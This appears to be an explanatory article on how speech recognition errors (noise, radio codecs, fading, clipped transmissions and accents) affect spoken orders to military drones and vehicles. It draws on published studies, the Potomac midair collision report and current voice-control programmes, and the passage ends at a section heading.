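# Speech recognition errors and invented transcripts in spoken military orders to machines

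## How a spoken order becomes a task for a machine

Voice tasking means directing drones, ground vehicles and other military machines with spoken orders in ordinary language. The operator says what a machine should do, and software translates the order into commands for the machine. Older voice interfaces responded only to fixed keywords, which the operator had to memorise. Current systems accept free phrasing, and their developers want one person to be able to direct several vehicles at once.

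Armies have practical reasons to want voice control. People talk faster than they type, and soldiers in combat would rather keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings (Breaking Defense, *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, January 2026). Vehicle crews are also shrinking. The next American Abrams tank, the M1E3, will carry three soldiers instead of four, and the planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle will have a crew of two instead of three, according to Łysoń (2026), in *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg*. The smaller crews will have more sensors, radios and drones to manage.

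The machine usually acts on a transcript of the spoken order, which may be wrong. A speech recogniser (software that turns speech into text, also called automatic speech recognition or ASR) can mistake one word for another, and some recognisers occasionally write fluent sentences that nobody said. Such an error may send a vehicle across a line it was meant to stay behind before anyone can correct the order. Most measurements of these errors come from civilian speech, so each one must be assessed for how far it applies to military use.

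### From the microphone to the vehicle

Take an order of ten words: "Drone two, do not cross the river, hold at fifty." Fifty here means fifty metres above the ground. In a typical chain the order passes through these stages:

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The operator's voice, along with engine noise, wind and other people talking | A digital recording of all of it |
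| Radio link | The recording | Compressed speech, which the far end rebuilds with some detail missing |
| Speech recogniser | The rebuilt sound | A transcript, i.e. a line of text |
| Language model | The transcript, usually with a list of vehicles and the commands each one accepts | A structured task |
| Planning software | The structured task, a map and the state of each vehicle | Routes, heights and timings |
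| Vehicle | Those machine commands | Movement, and status reports back to the operator |

A structured task resembles a form with fixed fields. For the order above, it might read: vehicle, 2; action, hold; height, 50 metres; forbidden, crossing the river. The planning software can execute or reject each field, but neither it nor the language model can check whether the operator really said "fifty". In this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, the recogniser writes a transcript and a separate language model acts on that text alone. The transcript omits everything in the audio except the words, such as a hesitation or a burst of static over one syllable. Some newer language models take in the sound directly, which removes this bottleneck but raises other questions.

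A short order can require a lot of work from the language model. Breaking Defense reported that guidance to companies in a current Pentagon contest includes the order "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". To carry that out, each of five particular boats needs a position with the correct spacing and angle. A second sample order tells the craft to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a named line. The software must keep checking for that condition while the craft hold position.

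Real systems depart from this scheme in two ways that matter for errors. The first is whether the radio comes before or after the recogniser. In a demonstration described by Military Times (2025), an operator used a headset and a push-to-talk radio to tell a small quadcopter to climb 125 feet and move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. Another demonstration, with the Black Hornet micro-drone, relied on a computer that the soldier wore, according to Łysoń. If the recogniser runs on the soldier's own equipment, the radio can carry a finished command instead of a voice. This helps because a data link can detect a damaged message and have it resent, whereas a recogniser will usually transcribe damaged speech anyway.

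The other departure concerns the language model. Both demonstrations used Anura, software from the American company Primordial Labs. Its chief executive, Lee Ritholtz, told Military Times in March 2025 that Anura contained no large language models and ran entirely on local hardware. He said the software works out the operator's intent, breaks it into a sequence of instructions, tracks the status of each and changes them as events require. Findings about how large language models handle a faulty transcript therefore apply to some voice-tasking systems, but perhaps not to Anura as it was then. Speech recognition errors can still affect any system that takes spoken orders through a transcript.

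### Inside the recogniser

Many current recognisers have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The best known is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Software first cuts the recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice holds at each pitch. The encoder, a neural network, turns these measurements into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing one moment of the sound in the context of what came before and after it.

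The decoder, a second network, then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It has two things to go on: the encoder's summary of the sound, and the tokens it has already written. For a sound x and a text of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole text is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

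The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special token that marks the end.

Suppose the decoder has written "hold at". Its training text makes a number likely next, and clear sound will settle whether that number is "fifty" or "fifteen". If static covers the second syllable, the decoder still outputs one or the other, and the word looks no different in the transcript from those around it. Relying on earlier words usually helps, because it lets a recogniser restore a swallowed syllable much as a human listener does. It also means that errors tend to be plausible English, which makes them hard to spot later, and that under some conditions the decoder will keep producing text when nobody is speaking.

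### Counting word errors

To measure a recogniser, researchers compare its transcript with what a person actually said and count three kinds of error. With the river order as the example:

- Substitution: the recogniser writes one word in place of another. "Hold at fifty" becomes "hold at fifteen", and the drone descends by 35 metres.
- Deletion: a spoken word goes missing. "Do not cross the river" becomes "do cross the river".
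- Insertion: the transcript contains a word that the operator did not say. "Hold at fifty" becomes "hold at one fifty", and the drone climbs to 150 metres.

The word error rate adds up the three counts and divides by the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Each of the three faulty transcripts above contains one error in ten words, so each has a word error rate of 10%. A transcript that only drops "the" before "river" has the same rate, although that error is harmless. The rate is a poor guide for orders because it gives every word the same weight, even though a changed number can send the vehicle elsewhere and a lost "not" can reverse the order. Researchers could weight words by their consequences, but the weights would depend on the mission. The rate is also undefined when N is zero, so text that a recogniser invents from silence or engine noise needs a separate count.

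The second reason is that the system has to transcribe every word of an order correctly, or at least every important word. If each word has the same chance w of being wrong, and errors are independent, the system transcribes an order of n words without error with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. Even at a low word error rate of 2.5%, this probability is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, for a ten-word order, so more than one order in five contains a mistake. At 10%, only about 35% of ten-word orders are free of errors. Longer orders are more likely to contain a mistake, and at 2.5% only about 60% of twenty-word orders are free of errors.

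Treating word errors as independent is a simplification, because a burst of noise or an unfamiliar accent will spoil several words together. For a given word error rate, this clustering leaves more orders intact. For example, a hundred ten-word orders with 25 word errors among them again have an error rate of 2.5%. If each error falls in a different order, 75 orders are intact. If five orders contain five errors each, 95 are intact and the other five are probably nonsense. The second case may well be safer, since a language model or an operator is more likely to detect nonsense than a single wrong digit.

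### The Navy's 97% requirement

*Automated Radio Operator Utterance Recognition for US Navy Training* (Ulinski, Medjuck and colleagues, 2024) describes software that replaces an instructor in grading trainee shipboard radio operators. The trainee answers a simulated radio call, and the software judges whether the answer is correct. Some answers had to be word for word, while others had to open with a salutation and include a phrase from each of several required groups, with any number of extra words allowed. The Navy required the software to judge whole messages correctly in 97% of cases on average.

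The team took this to mean that 97% of answers must contain no word errors, and contrasted it with the 2.5% word error rate of OpenAI's best Whisper model in 2023. If word errors are independent, the word error rate must be about 0.3%, roughly an eighth of Whisper's, for 97% of ten-word messages to contain no errors.

Ulinski and colleagues improved recognition by adapting the software to the expected answers. They combined QuartzNet, a recogniser of a different design from Whisper, and a model of word sequences drawn from the Navy's list of answers, then added spellings that the software should treat as equivalent. Without these alternative spellings, the system accepted only 51% of 3,310 correct word-for-word recordings, in large part because the recogniser often wrote "i" where the trainee had said "aye". Accepting "i" raised the figure to 90%. Further entries, such as "loo boil" for "lube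 oil", raised it to 97.5%, and the final word error rate on these recordings was 0.16%.

A word error rate doesn't show how much each error matters. Mistaking "aye" for "i" would have harmed nobody, yet it made nearly four in ten correct answers fail. An order-taking system that strict would constantly refuse good orders. But the more lenient versions passed more wrong answers. The team also recorded 1,646 answers with a deliberate mistake, made by removing, replacing or adding a word or phrase at random. The strict version wrongly passed 9 of them, the version that accepted "i" passed 28, and the final version passed 41, or 2.5%. A wrong pass matters little in a classroom, but in voice tasking it would mean that a vehicle accepted an order with a changed word.

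The 97.5% is also close to a best case. The software was given the expected answer in advance, which is possible when grading a trainee but not when a vehicle receives an order. Thirteen speakers made the recordings in reasonably quiet conditions with their own microphones, and the team left out recordings in which the speaker slurred, mispronounced words, talked too fast or was too quiet. The team also refined the list of accepted spellings on the same collection of recordings it used for the final score. Ulinski and colleagues acknowledge that they would have liked more accents and recordings from the headset that trainees will wear. Their project shows that very low error rates are possible with a closed list of messages and cooperative speakers. It offers little evidence about free phrasing over a radio in a moving vehicle, which is what the developers of voice tasking are promising.

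### Who is building voice tasking, and how far it has got

Anura is probably the closest to regular use. Roaten's *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units* describes a February 2025 demonstration in Virginia, where operators flew two models of small drone by voice to show how Army special operations soldiers were using the software. The Army had at least 8,000 licences that year for experimentation, testing and training, and planned trials in the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division. According to company statements in Bipsiq's *Primordial Labs Raises $18 Million in Series A Led by Ballistic Ventures* (2026), by November 2026 Primordial Labs was delivering licences to units of the Army and of Special Operations Command, and had connected Anura to more than a dozen types of platform. Licence counts are weak evidence of how often soldiers use the software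 to give orders outside exercises.

Primordial Labs (2026) has so far only announced its move into tanks, making public on 7 October 2026 a master teaming agreement with General Dynamics Land Systems, which builds the Abrams. Singsit (2026) reports in *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* that the two firms agreed to explore the technology on combat vehicles. Łysoń reports that the candidates are the Abrams, the Stryker troop carrier and the XM30, and that the first uses exclude firing weapons and operating fire control. A soldier might instead switch radio networks, select a camera, prepare a report or tell a robot to follow vehicle seven from the south-east at a distance of 50 metres. A recogniser could get either number or the direction in that last order wrong without making the sentence sound odd. Keeping weapons out of the first version limits the damage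 from such an error, though a heavy vehicle or a drone in the wrong place can still hurt people.

The Australian start-up Breaker Industries and Rheinmetall Defence Australia are developing Avalon, an interface for the Boxer armoured vehicle. Arthur (2026), in *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight*, reports that in a demonstration a soldier with less than half an hour of training directed a swarm of drones through the vehicle's standard headset and microphone while also doing the normal work of a crew commander. Trials are due in mid-2027.

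The Russian research and production centre Ushkuinik presented a comparable system for groups of air and ground drones at a congress in St Petersburg in October 2026, according to a TASS report relayed in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* (Миронов, 2026). The operator speaks or types a command into an application. The software recognises the command, checks it, analyses whether the machines can do the task and divides the work among them. The operator then confirms the start. The feasibility check would catch an order to fly beyond a drone's range, but it would pass a misheard order that the drones can carry out, so the operator's confirmation is the main safeguard against such errors. The report does not mention any unit that uses the system.

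The largest effort by announced prize money is the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and offered up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026) asked for software that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution" and works with any make of vehicle. Companies compete in a series of increasingly hard sprints and drop out if they fail one. Breaking Defense judged that voice was probably the hardest part, because spoken communication with AI lagged behind text. The guidance to companies also requires the software to work over an intermittent connection and to show operators accurately what they can and cannot reach, "preventing false assumptions of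 control".

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' voice commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets. DroneDJ (2026) describes OpenAI's part as the "mission control" element of a bid led by Applied Intuition. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also entered the Pentagon contest, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its submission had been successful, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

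Some defence officials would like every company to keep to a role like OpenAI's. They told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control how drones behave, The Decoder reports. This restriction makes sense as a limit on what a model may decide, but it does less to address faulty transcripts, because a misheard word becomes a task during translation. For example, a model with no authority over targets can still pass on the wrong grid reference.

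On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the orchestrator programme had advanced and promised to publish the results of the challenge when it ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It is unclear whether those results will include speech error rates. None of the announcements and press accounts of Anura, Avalon, the Russian system or the orchestrator gives a word error rate or the share of spoken orders that the machines carried out correctly.

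## What radio links, noise and clipped transmissions do to recognition

The evidence on how damaged sound affects recognition comes from police, firefighters, pilots and radio amateurs, and from simulations. Noise at the microphone affects every voice-tasking system, but radio damage matters only when the voice travels over the radio link before reaching the recogniser. The studies report errors per word or per answer and rarely say which speech sounds were missing, so what this section says about missing sounds is based on the acoustics of speech.

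### Noise at the microphone

Speech sounds vary widely in power. The vowel in "all" carries several hundred times as much as the "th" in "three", and "f" is almost as weak. Steady hiss from wind, a jet engine or tyres therefore hides the weak consonants first and leaves the vowels. The recogniser then usually substitutes a word with the same vowel. It can confuse "five" with "nine", for example, which is why radio operators say "niner". The rumble of a diesel engine or a rotor is lower in pitch and can mask the hum of the vocal cords, which makes "b" harder to tell from "p", and "d" from "t". A gunshot covers all pitches at once and may overload the microphone. It can remove a whole syllable, and the recogniser then either skips the word or writes a likely one in its place.

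The signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB), compares the power of the speech with that of the noise. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

Barry and Williamson (2004), in *Performance Assessment of DynaSpeak Speech Recognition System on Inflight Databases*, tested a compact recogniser on American military recordings from three flight-test programmes. In one programme, eleven pilots sat in the back of a twin-propeller OV-10A and read out 91 set phrases. The average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 25 dB in a quiet room to 17 dB in level flight and 7 dB in a spiral dive at three times normal gravity. With the best settings, the word error rate rose from 0.6% in the quiet room to 2.2% in level flight and 2.8% in the dive. Substitutions made up 710 of the 741 errors across all conditions. The software could output only phrases that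 fitted its list of valid commands, so noise mostly turned one plausible command into another.

Individual pilots differed widely from those averages. Under a less favourable configuration, the word error rate in the dive was 42% for one pilot, whose voice was about 3 dB weaker than the noise, and 6% for another at nearly the same speech-to-noise ratio. A software setting traded missing words against extra ones. At the extreme that favoured extra words, the recogniser inserted 434 words into 17,153 spoken through oxygen masks. With an open boom microphone, it inserted only 68 into 48,141. Breath noise inside the mask is a likely reason for the difference.

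These results are of historical interest because the pilots read from a short closed list, the recordings never passed over a radio, and the recogniser worked differently from today's. Acceleration also strains the speaker's voice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of that strain from the effect of the noise.

The choice of microphone can matter as much as the noise. *A Smart-Glasses for Emergency Medical Services via Multimodal Multitask Learning* (2025) reports tests of Whisper on the same speech recorded on two microphones at once. The smallest model had a word error rate of 13.9% with a HyperX microphone and 31.5% with the one built into Google Glass. Larger models were less affected by the change of microphone, but a soldier's wearable computer has limited room for them.

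### Narrow channels and speech codecs

Whisper accepts sound at frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but voice radios carry far less. Rowe and Valin (2025), in *RADE*, imitated an ordinary shortwave voice channel by keeping only the band from 300 to 2,700 hertz. The FM and digital radios in police cars and taxis stay below 4,000 hertz, according to Rowe and Bece (2025), in *RADE for Land Mobile Radio*. Most of the energy of an "s" lies above both limits. The rest sounds like a faint "f" or nothing, so "sixty" sounds more like "fifty", and "drones" can become "drone", which turns an order to a group into an order to one machine.

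Speech recognition can still be accurate with narrow bandwidth. Barry and Williamson's recordings also contained nothing above 4,000 hertz, yet the best error rates averaged between 1% and 2%. This was possible because the software chose from a closed list of commands with few similar-sounding words.

Digital radios also use a speech codec to compress the voice into few bits. For every few hundredths of a second of speech, codecs in narrow channels send a rough outline of the spectrum, the pitch of the voice, and a marker for whether the sound is a hum, like a vowel, or a hiss, like an "s". The receiver builds an artificial voice from these numbers, not from the original sound wave. Fine differences between consonants disappear in the outline, and a wrong marker can turn a "z" into an "s".

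The scheme works well for one voice in quiet surroundings. When an engine or a second speaker is also audible, the radio may measure the wrong pitch, and the receiver then produces a garbled voice instead of a clear voice with noise behind it. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) describes two American studies of this problem in firefighting noise. In the earlier study, listeners understood analogue FM radios better than digital ones, and in some environments every radio failed. In the later study, updated digital radios did better than analogue FM. Codecs can evidently improve, so a test of one generation is a poor guide to the next. Both studies measured how well people, rather than speech recognisers, understood the transmissions.

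On a clean link, compression seems to add few recognition errors beyond those the narrow channel already causes. Rowe and Bece passed audiobook recordings through the open-source codec Codec 2 at 3,200 bits per second, without bit errors. Whisper's word error rate matched its rate for analogue FM with a strong signal. Many military radios use lower bit rates. MELPe, a NATO-standard codec, works at 2,400 bits per second or less.

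In *Robust Speech Recognition over Narrowband Communications Channels in Tactical Battlefield Environments*, George, Goodman and colleagues note that earlier efforts to recognise coded speech had failed. Their system let commanders in the field query a headquarters database by voice over such a link, and they report that it performed well even with battlefield noise. It combined a codec with a noise filter and relied on a limited vocabulary, as the cockpit systems did.

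### Bursts of bit errors

A weak or disturbed digital link flips some of the bits it carries. Radios add spare bits so that the receiver can repair a limited number of errors. Beyond that limit, the codec synthesises the voice from wrong values, which can change a vowel, replace a consonant with a chirp or drop a syllable. Rowe and Valin sent 500 audiobook samples through simulated shortwave links and transcribed the results with Whisper. With the digital voice system FreeDV 700D, the error rate jumped when the signal-to-noise ratio fell to about −2 dB. Analogue voice got worse gradually. An operator on an analogue link can therefore hear the signal getting worse and repeat an order, while a digital link may sound acceptable until shortly before it fails.

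Errors often arrive in bursts. Janak and colleagues at Columbia University, funded by the American standards institute NIST, tested how these bursts affect human listeners and speech recognisers. They generated 60 recordings with Google's speech synthesiser, all in one female voice. Each recording began with "Reporting license plate", followed by a random New Jersey number (one letter, two digits and three more letters) spelled in the NATO alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo" and so on).

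The team compressed each recording with either P.25 Phase 2, a standard for American police and fire radio, or AMR wideband, a mobile telephony codec that carries a wider range of frequencies. They then damaged the bits in bursts of size 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and converted the result back into sound. Twenty-nine people recruited online heard each recording once and typed the plate number, giving 1,737 usable answers. Google's cloud recogniser and the medium and large versions of Whisper transcribed the same damaged recordings. A small program matched each transcribed word to the nearest word of the NATO alphabet and wrote out the plate. The score was the number of single-character changes needed to correct the answer, up to six.

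| Recogniser | P.25, burst size 1 | AMR wideband, burst size 1 | Either codec, burst sizes 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Humans better | Humans better | Humans better |
| Whisper medium | Whisper slightly ahead, not significant | Humans better | Humans better |
| Whisper large | Whisper slightly ahead, not significant | Humans slightly ahead, not significant | Humans better |

Humans' advantage over the recognisers grew as the bursts got longer. Google's recogniser did worst overall, and the large Whisper model beat the medium one in 25 of 29 runs.

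Janak and colleagues conclude that Whisper outperformed people on short bursts with the P.25 codec, but the evidence is thin. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the caption to the results chart gives the probability of errors at burst size 1 as zero, while the method description gives 1% for every size. If the caption is right, both differences concern undamaged recordings, and people did significantly better than every recogniser once there was any damage. Longer bursts also damaged more bits, because the chance of a burst starting stayed the same, so the study cannot separate the effect of burst length from that of the total damage.

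Human listeners and Google's recogniser did better with AMR wideband than with P.25 at every burst size. Whisper did better with P.25 at sizes 1 and 2 and with AMR wideband from size 4 upwards. An army that chooses a codec by asking people how it sounds may therefore choose the wrong one for its recogniser.

The direction of the result is more likely to carry over to military use than its size. The test used a synthetic voice without background noise, which is easier to recognise than a soldier speaking in a vehicle. The recognisers date from about 2023, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The listeners were members of the public using their own equipment, and trained radio operators would probably have done better. Plate numbers give a recogniser no context for restoring a damaged letter or digit. The same is true of call signs and grid references, where an error can send the wrong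 vehicle or send a vehicle to the wrong place.

### Fading

A radio signal usually reaches a moving receiver along several paths, because buildings and hills reflect it. The copies reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, so the signal fades in and out as the receiver moves. The dips are roughly half a wavelength apart, which is about 33 centimetres at 450 megahertz, the frequency that Rowe and Bece simulated. A vehicle at 60 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 20 milliseconds, so it passes through several dips during one syllable. A soldier on foot passes through one about every quarter of a second, and a deep dip at walking pace may remove most of a short word.

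FM receivers make deep fades worse than they need be. As long as the signal is strong enough, losing one decibel of signal costs one decibel of clarity. Below a threshold, which Rowe and Bece place at a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB for a test tone, each further decibel costs about three. For a fade that reaches d decibels below the threshold,

signal-to-noise ratio = 12 − 3d

A drop of 4 dB past the threshold therefore makes the noise as strong as the tone. The noise also changes from a steady hiss to sharp clicks, so a recogniser receives good sound with short patches of speech missing. Short words such as "not" are especially likely to be lost, because one patch can cover the whole word.

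Rowe and Bece ran 500 audiobook samples through simulated FM channels, some steady and some fading, and transcribed the output with Whisper. They compared ordinary analogue FM with their own neural codec, which sends a wider band of speech over the same kind of radio. In the fading channel, analogue FM needed a signal about ten times as strong to reach the same word error rate as the codec. Changing the radio could therefore remove some recognition errors without any change to the recogniser. However, Rowe and Bece were testing a codec they had designed, and they did not simulate a conventional digital radio because they had difficulty obtaining the full software for one. They argue that analogue FM is a reasonable stand-in because its speech quality is similar. Their model also leaves out jamming and frequency hopping, which military links have to deal with.

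### Recordings from working radio networks

Simulations change one thing at a time, whereas a real transmission may combine engine noise, a poor microphone, a codec and a fade. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 62,000 police transmissions, or 46 hours of audio, transcribed by people. Transcription was difficult for people as well as for recognisers. This complicates every error rate for real radio, since the reference transcript may itself be wrong. The average transmission lasts less than three seconds, so even half a second of damage affects a large share of the message.

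Recognition errors are spread unevenly across air traffic recordings. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) examines the output of a strong recogniser on recordings from LiveATC, a service that streams audio from volunteers' receivers. The average word error rate was 26.8%, but 24% of the transcripts had a rate of 40% or more, and 9% had a rate above 60%. A volunteer's receiver on the ground may well pick up less than a cockpit radio does, so the average probably overstates the errors in a purpose-built system. The spread is more informative, because a developer who reports only an average leaves out the minority of messages in which most of the content is lost.

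The newest measurement on real operational radio comes from Latvia, where Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026) collected traffic with narrow channels, background noise, specialist terms and broken-off sentences. They tested Latvian-adapted versions of Whisper and of MMS, another multilingual recogniser. Both did far worse on the radio traffic than on the usual Latvian benchmarks. Cleaning up the audio first made it sound better to people but helped recognition little, and often harmed it. A noise filter can also remove traces of consonants that the recogniser would have used, or leave behind sounds unlike anything in the recogniser's training data.

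Dargis and colleagues attribute most of the errors to a mismatch between the training data and the way people talk on the radio, and less to the damaged sound itself. The Columbia study does not contradict this, because it used the same speakers and vocabulary throughout and so could show only the effect of the damage. The Latvian finding is fairly encouraging for military developers, because an army can record its own radio traffic and train on it, but can do little about the physical limits of radio. It is uncertain how far the result applies to English. Recognisers are trained on much less Latvian, so unfamiliar terms may cause more trouble in Latvian than in English.

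### Clipped and overlapping transmissions

On a push-to-talk radio, the user holds down a key to speak. Badly timed key presses remove whole words, even when the sound is otherwise good. Suppose the order is again "Drone two, do not cross the river, hold at fifty." If the operator presses the key too late and loses the first four words, the order becomes "cross the river, hold at fifty". Releasing it early can leave "hold at" without a height. Speech can also be lost without operator error, because some radio networks take a moment to open a channel after the key goes down, and anyone who starts talking at once loses the first syllable.

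A recogniser normally leaves no mark where words are missing. It transcribes what it received as one continuous line, so the clipped river order looks like a complete instruction to cross. Clipping causes deletion errors in runs of consecutive words.

When two people transmit at once, the result depends on the type of radio. Aircraft radios use amplitude modulation (AM), so the receiver picks up both signals mixed together, often with a loud whistle, and the recogniser has to transcribe two overlapping voices. An FM receiver tends to lock on to the stronger signal and suppress the weaker one, so the transcript may look flawless but omit an entire order from a more distant sender.

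Software can also clip speech. Many systems place a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether sound contains speech, in front of the recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested recognisers for live dictation on normal and whispered speech. One installation of Whisper with such a detector had a word error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers, nearly all of it from missing words. Another installation had an error rate of 2.1% on the same whispers. Several commercial services also left out more than a quarter of the whispered words. Dargis and colleagues, however, found that voice activity detection improved recognition of radio traffic more consistently than any other processing they tried. A detector may therefore help on a noisy channel but still delete a soldier's whispered order.

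### The collision near Washington

One accident shows how dangerous lost words can be, although the listeners were people, not speech recognisers. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter with the call sign PAT25 collided with a CRJ regional airliner that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents.

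The helicopter's crew had already complained to each other about broken transmissions from the tower. Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told them about the airliner and said it was circling to runway 33. Most arrivals that evening were heading straight for another runway, so the word "circling" was a clue that this aircraft would turn and cross the helicopter's route. Static covered the word, and the helicopter's recorder captured "for" instead. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the airliner. One of the pilots pressed the transmit key for 0.8 seconds during that instruction and blocked five words of it.

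| Time before the collision | The controller's words | What came through in the helicopter | What a recogniser there could have written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | "…feet circling runway three three" | "…feet for runway three three" | …feet for runway 33 |
| 17 s | "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J" | "PAT … C-R-J" | Pat CRJ |

The earlier error is slight by the usual measure, word error rate. One wrong word in a message of 22 gives a rate of under 5%, and the sentence still makes sense. The later message lost five of its seven words, if "C-R-J" counts as one. A reader of the transcript might notice that the fragment has no verb, but the crew did not ask for a repeat. Three seconds earlier the controller had asked whether they had the CRJ in sight, and the fragment would have fitted a repeat of that question. The instructor pilot answered that they had the aircraft in sight and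 asked to keep clear of it by eye. Software that uses the previous message to interpret the next could make the same mistake.

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Bramble (2026) told the NTSB that the controller did not know his instruction had failed to get through. The pilot's reply sounded like an answer to it. Bramble judged that if the crew had heard the words "pass behind", they might have asked a question or searched a wider area of sky. The NTSB says that hearing "circling" could possibly have alerted them to the airliner's path.

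Radio trouble was one factor among several, and nobody can say whether clear reception would have prevented the collision. The NTSB does not mention radio trouble in its statement of probable cause. It blames the Federal Aviation Administration for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and for failing to act on warnings about it. It also cites the reliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by eye, the helicopter crew's failure to do so effectively, the tower's heavy workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum height.

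According to the NTSB, no system in use alerts controllers when two transmissions overlap. A technical standard for radios that prevent this has existed since 1994, but only one manufacturer has obtained approval under it. The NTSB has recommended equipment that warns controllers or crews when a transmission is blocked, and a study of radio quality in military aircraft.

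## How accents and strained speech change the error rate

A recogniser can fail on a clean recording if its training data contained few voices like the speaker's. This effect has been measured best for accents. Shouting, fear, exertion and whispering also make a voice less like the calm, clear speech that makes up most training data.

### Why a recogniser does worse on rare voices

A recogniser learns from many hours of speech paired with text, adjusting its internal values until it can predict the text from the sound. If most of the speakers are American, it learns "fifteen" as a word with a strong second syllable and a clear final "n". A speaker who stresses the first syllable and barely pronounces the "n" produces something close to an American "fifty". The decoder then has little in the sound to distinguish the two words, so it relies more on which wording is common.

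The balance between the two words is roughly

odds of "fifteen" against "fifty" = F × L

where F is how many times better the sound fits "fifteen", and L is how many times likelier "fifteen" is after the earlier words. Suppose that "fifty" is three times as common after "hold at", so L is 1/3. With a familiar accent F might be 20, which gives odds of nearly 7 to 1 for the right word. With an unfamiliar accent F might be only 1.5. The odds drop to 1 to 2, the recogniser writes "fifty", and a drone that should hold at 15 metres holds at 50. Whisper does not calculate F and L separately, but the effect is similar.

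*CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recognisers on short English answers recorded by 88 speakers from 50 countries. Three language tutors graded the strength of each accent. On average, the word error rate was about twice as high for heavy accents as for native speakers. Depending on the recogniser, error rates were 34% to 68% for one-word answers, which are as short as the order "stop", and 7% to 24% for full sentences. The difference is probably because a single word has no surrounding words to help identify it.

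Mispronunciation does not explain all the errors. The tutors also checked 402 recordings and marked those with acceptable pronunciation. Whisper, which did best, still made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors had accepted. Only two people made these recordings, so the share could be quite different for other speakers.

The recognisers made fewer errors when they also received the question before each answer, and the improvement was largest for single words and stronger accents. But they also became more likely to replace a speaker's wrong answer with the expected one. For example, some speakers had to answer "in the motion" when asked where an ocean fish lives, and a recogniser given the question is more likely to write "in the ocean". Similarly, a recogniser given the mission plan may make fewer errors on routine orders from an accented operator, but overwrite an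 order that departs from the plan.

### The Singapore Air Force study

Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), who work for the Republic of Singapore Air Force, wrote *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* with military use in mind. They took recordings of Southeast Asian-accented air traffic control from an internal archive because the public collections contain mostly Western accents. After reducing the noise in the recordings, they fine-tuned (further trained) two Whisper models, Small and Large v3 Turbo, on 37 hours of them. They chose these models partly because military computers are often short of memory and power.

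They then tested the models on their own recordings and on two public collections. ATCOSIM contains German, Swiss and French accents, and ATCO2 contains less accented English. The table gives word error rates, which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Model | Southeast Asian | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small, as released | 122.6% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Whisper Small, fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 70.4% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
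| Whisper Small, fine-tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 9.8% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Large v3 Turbo, as released | 119.7% | 89.9% | 81.7% |
| Large v3 Turbo, fine-tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 11.8% | 51.5% | 41.1% |

Accent explains only part of the large drop to 9.82%. The released models also did very badly on the two public collections, so much of the initial error must have come from radio noise, fast speech and air traffic phrases. Number format may have contributed too, since a recogniser's output of "350" can be scored as an error when the reference transcript has "three five zero". Fine-tuning on Southeast Asian speech cut errors on both public collections by over 40%, presumably because the models learned features common to all air traffic radio.

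In the study, the fine-tuned models had error rates of 41% to 57% on the public collections, which suggests that they handle other accents poorly, although place names and local phrases also differ there. A single average also does not show how error rates vary among speakers of Southeast Asia's many first languages. If the same controllers spoke in both the training and the test recordings, a new controller would probably get worse results. Even at an error rate of 9.82%, most ten-word orders would probably contain an error.

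### Whether the gap has narrowed

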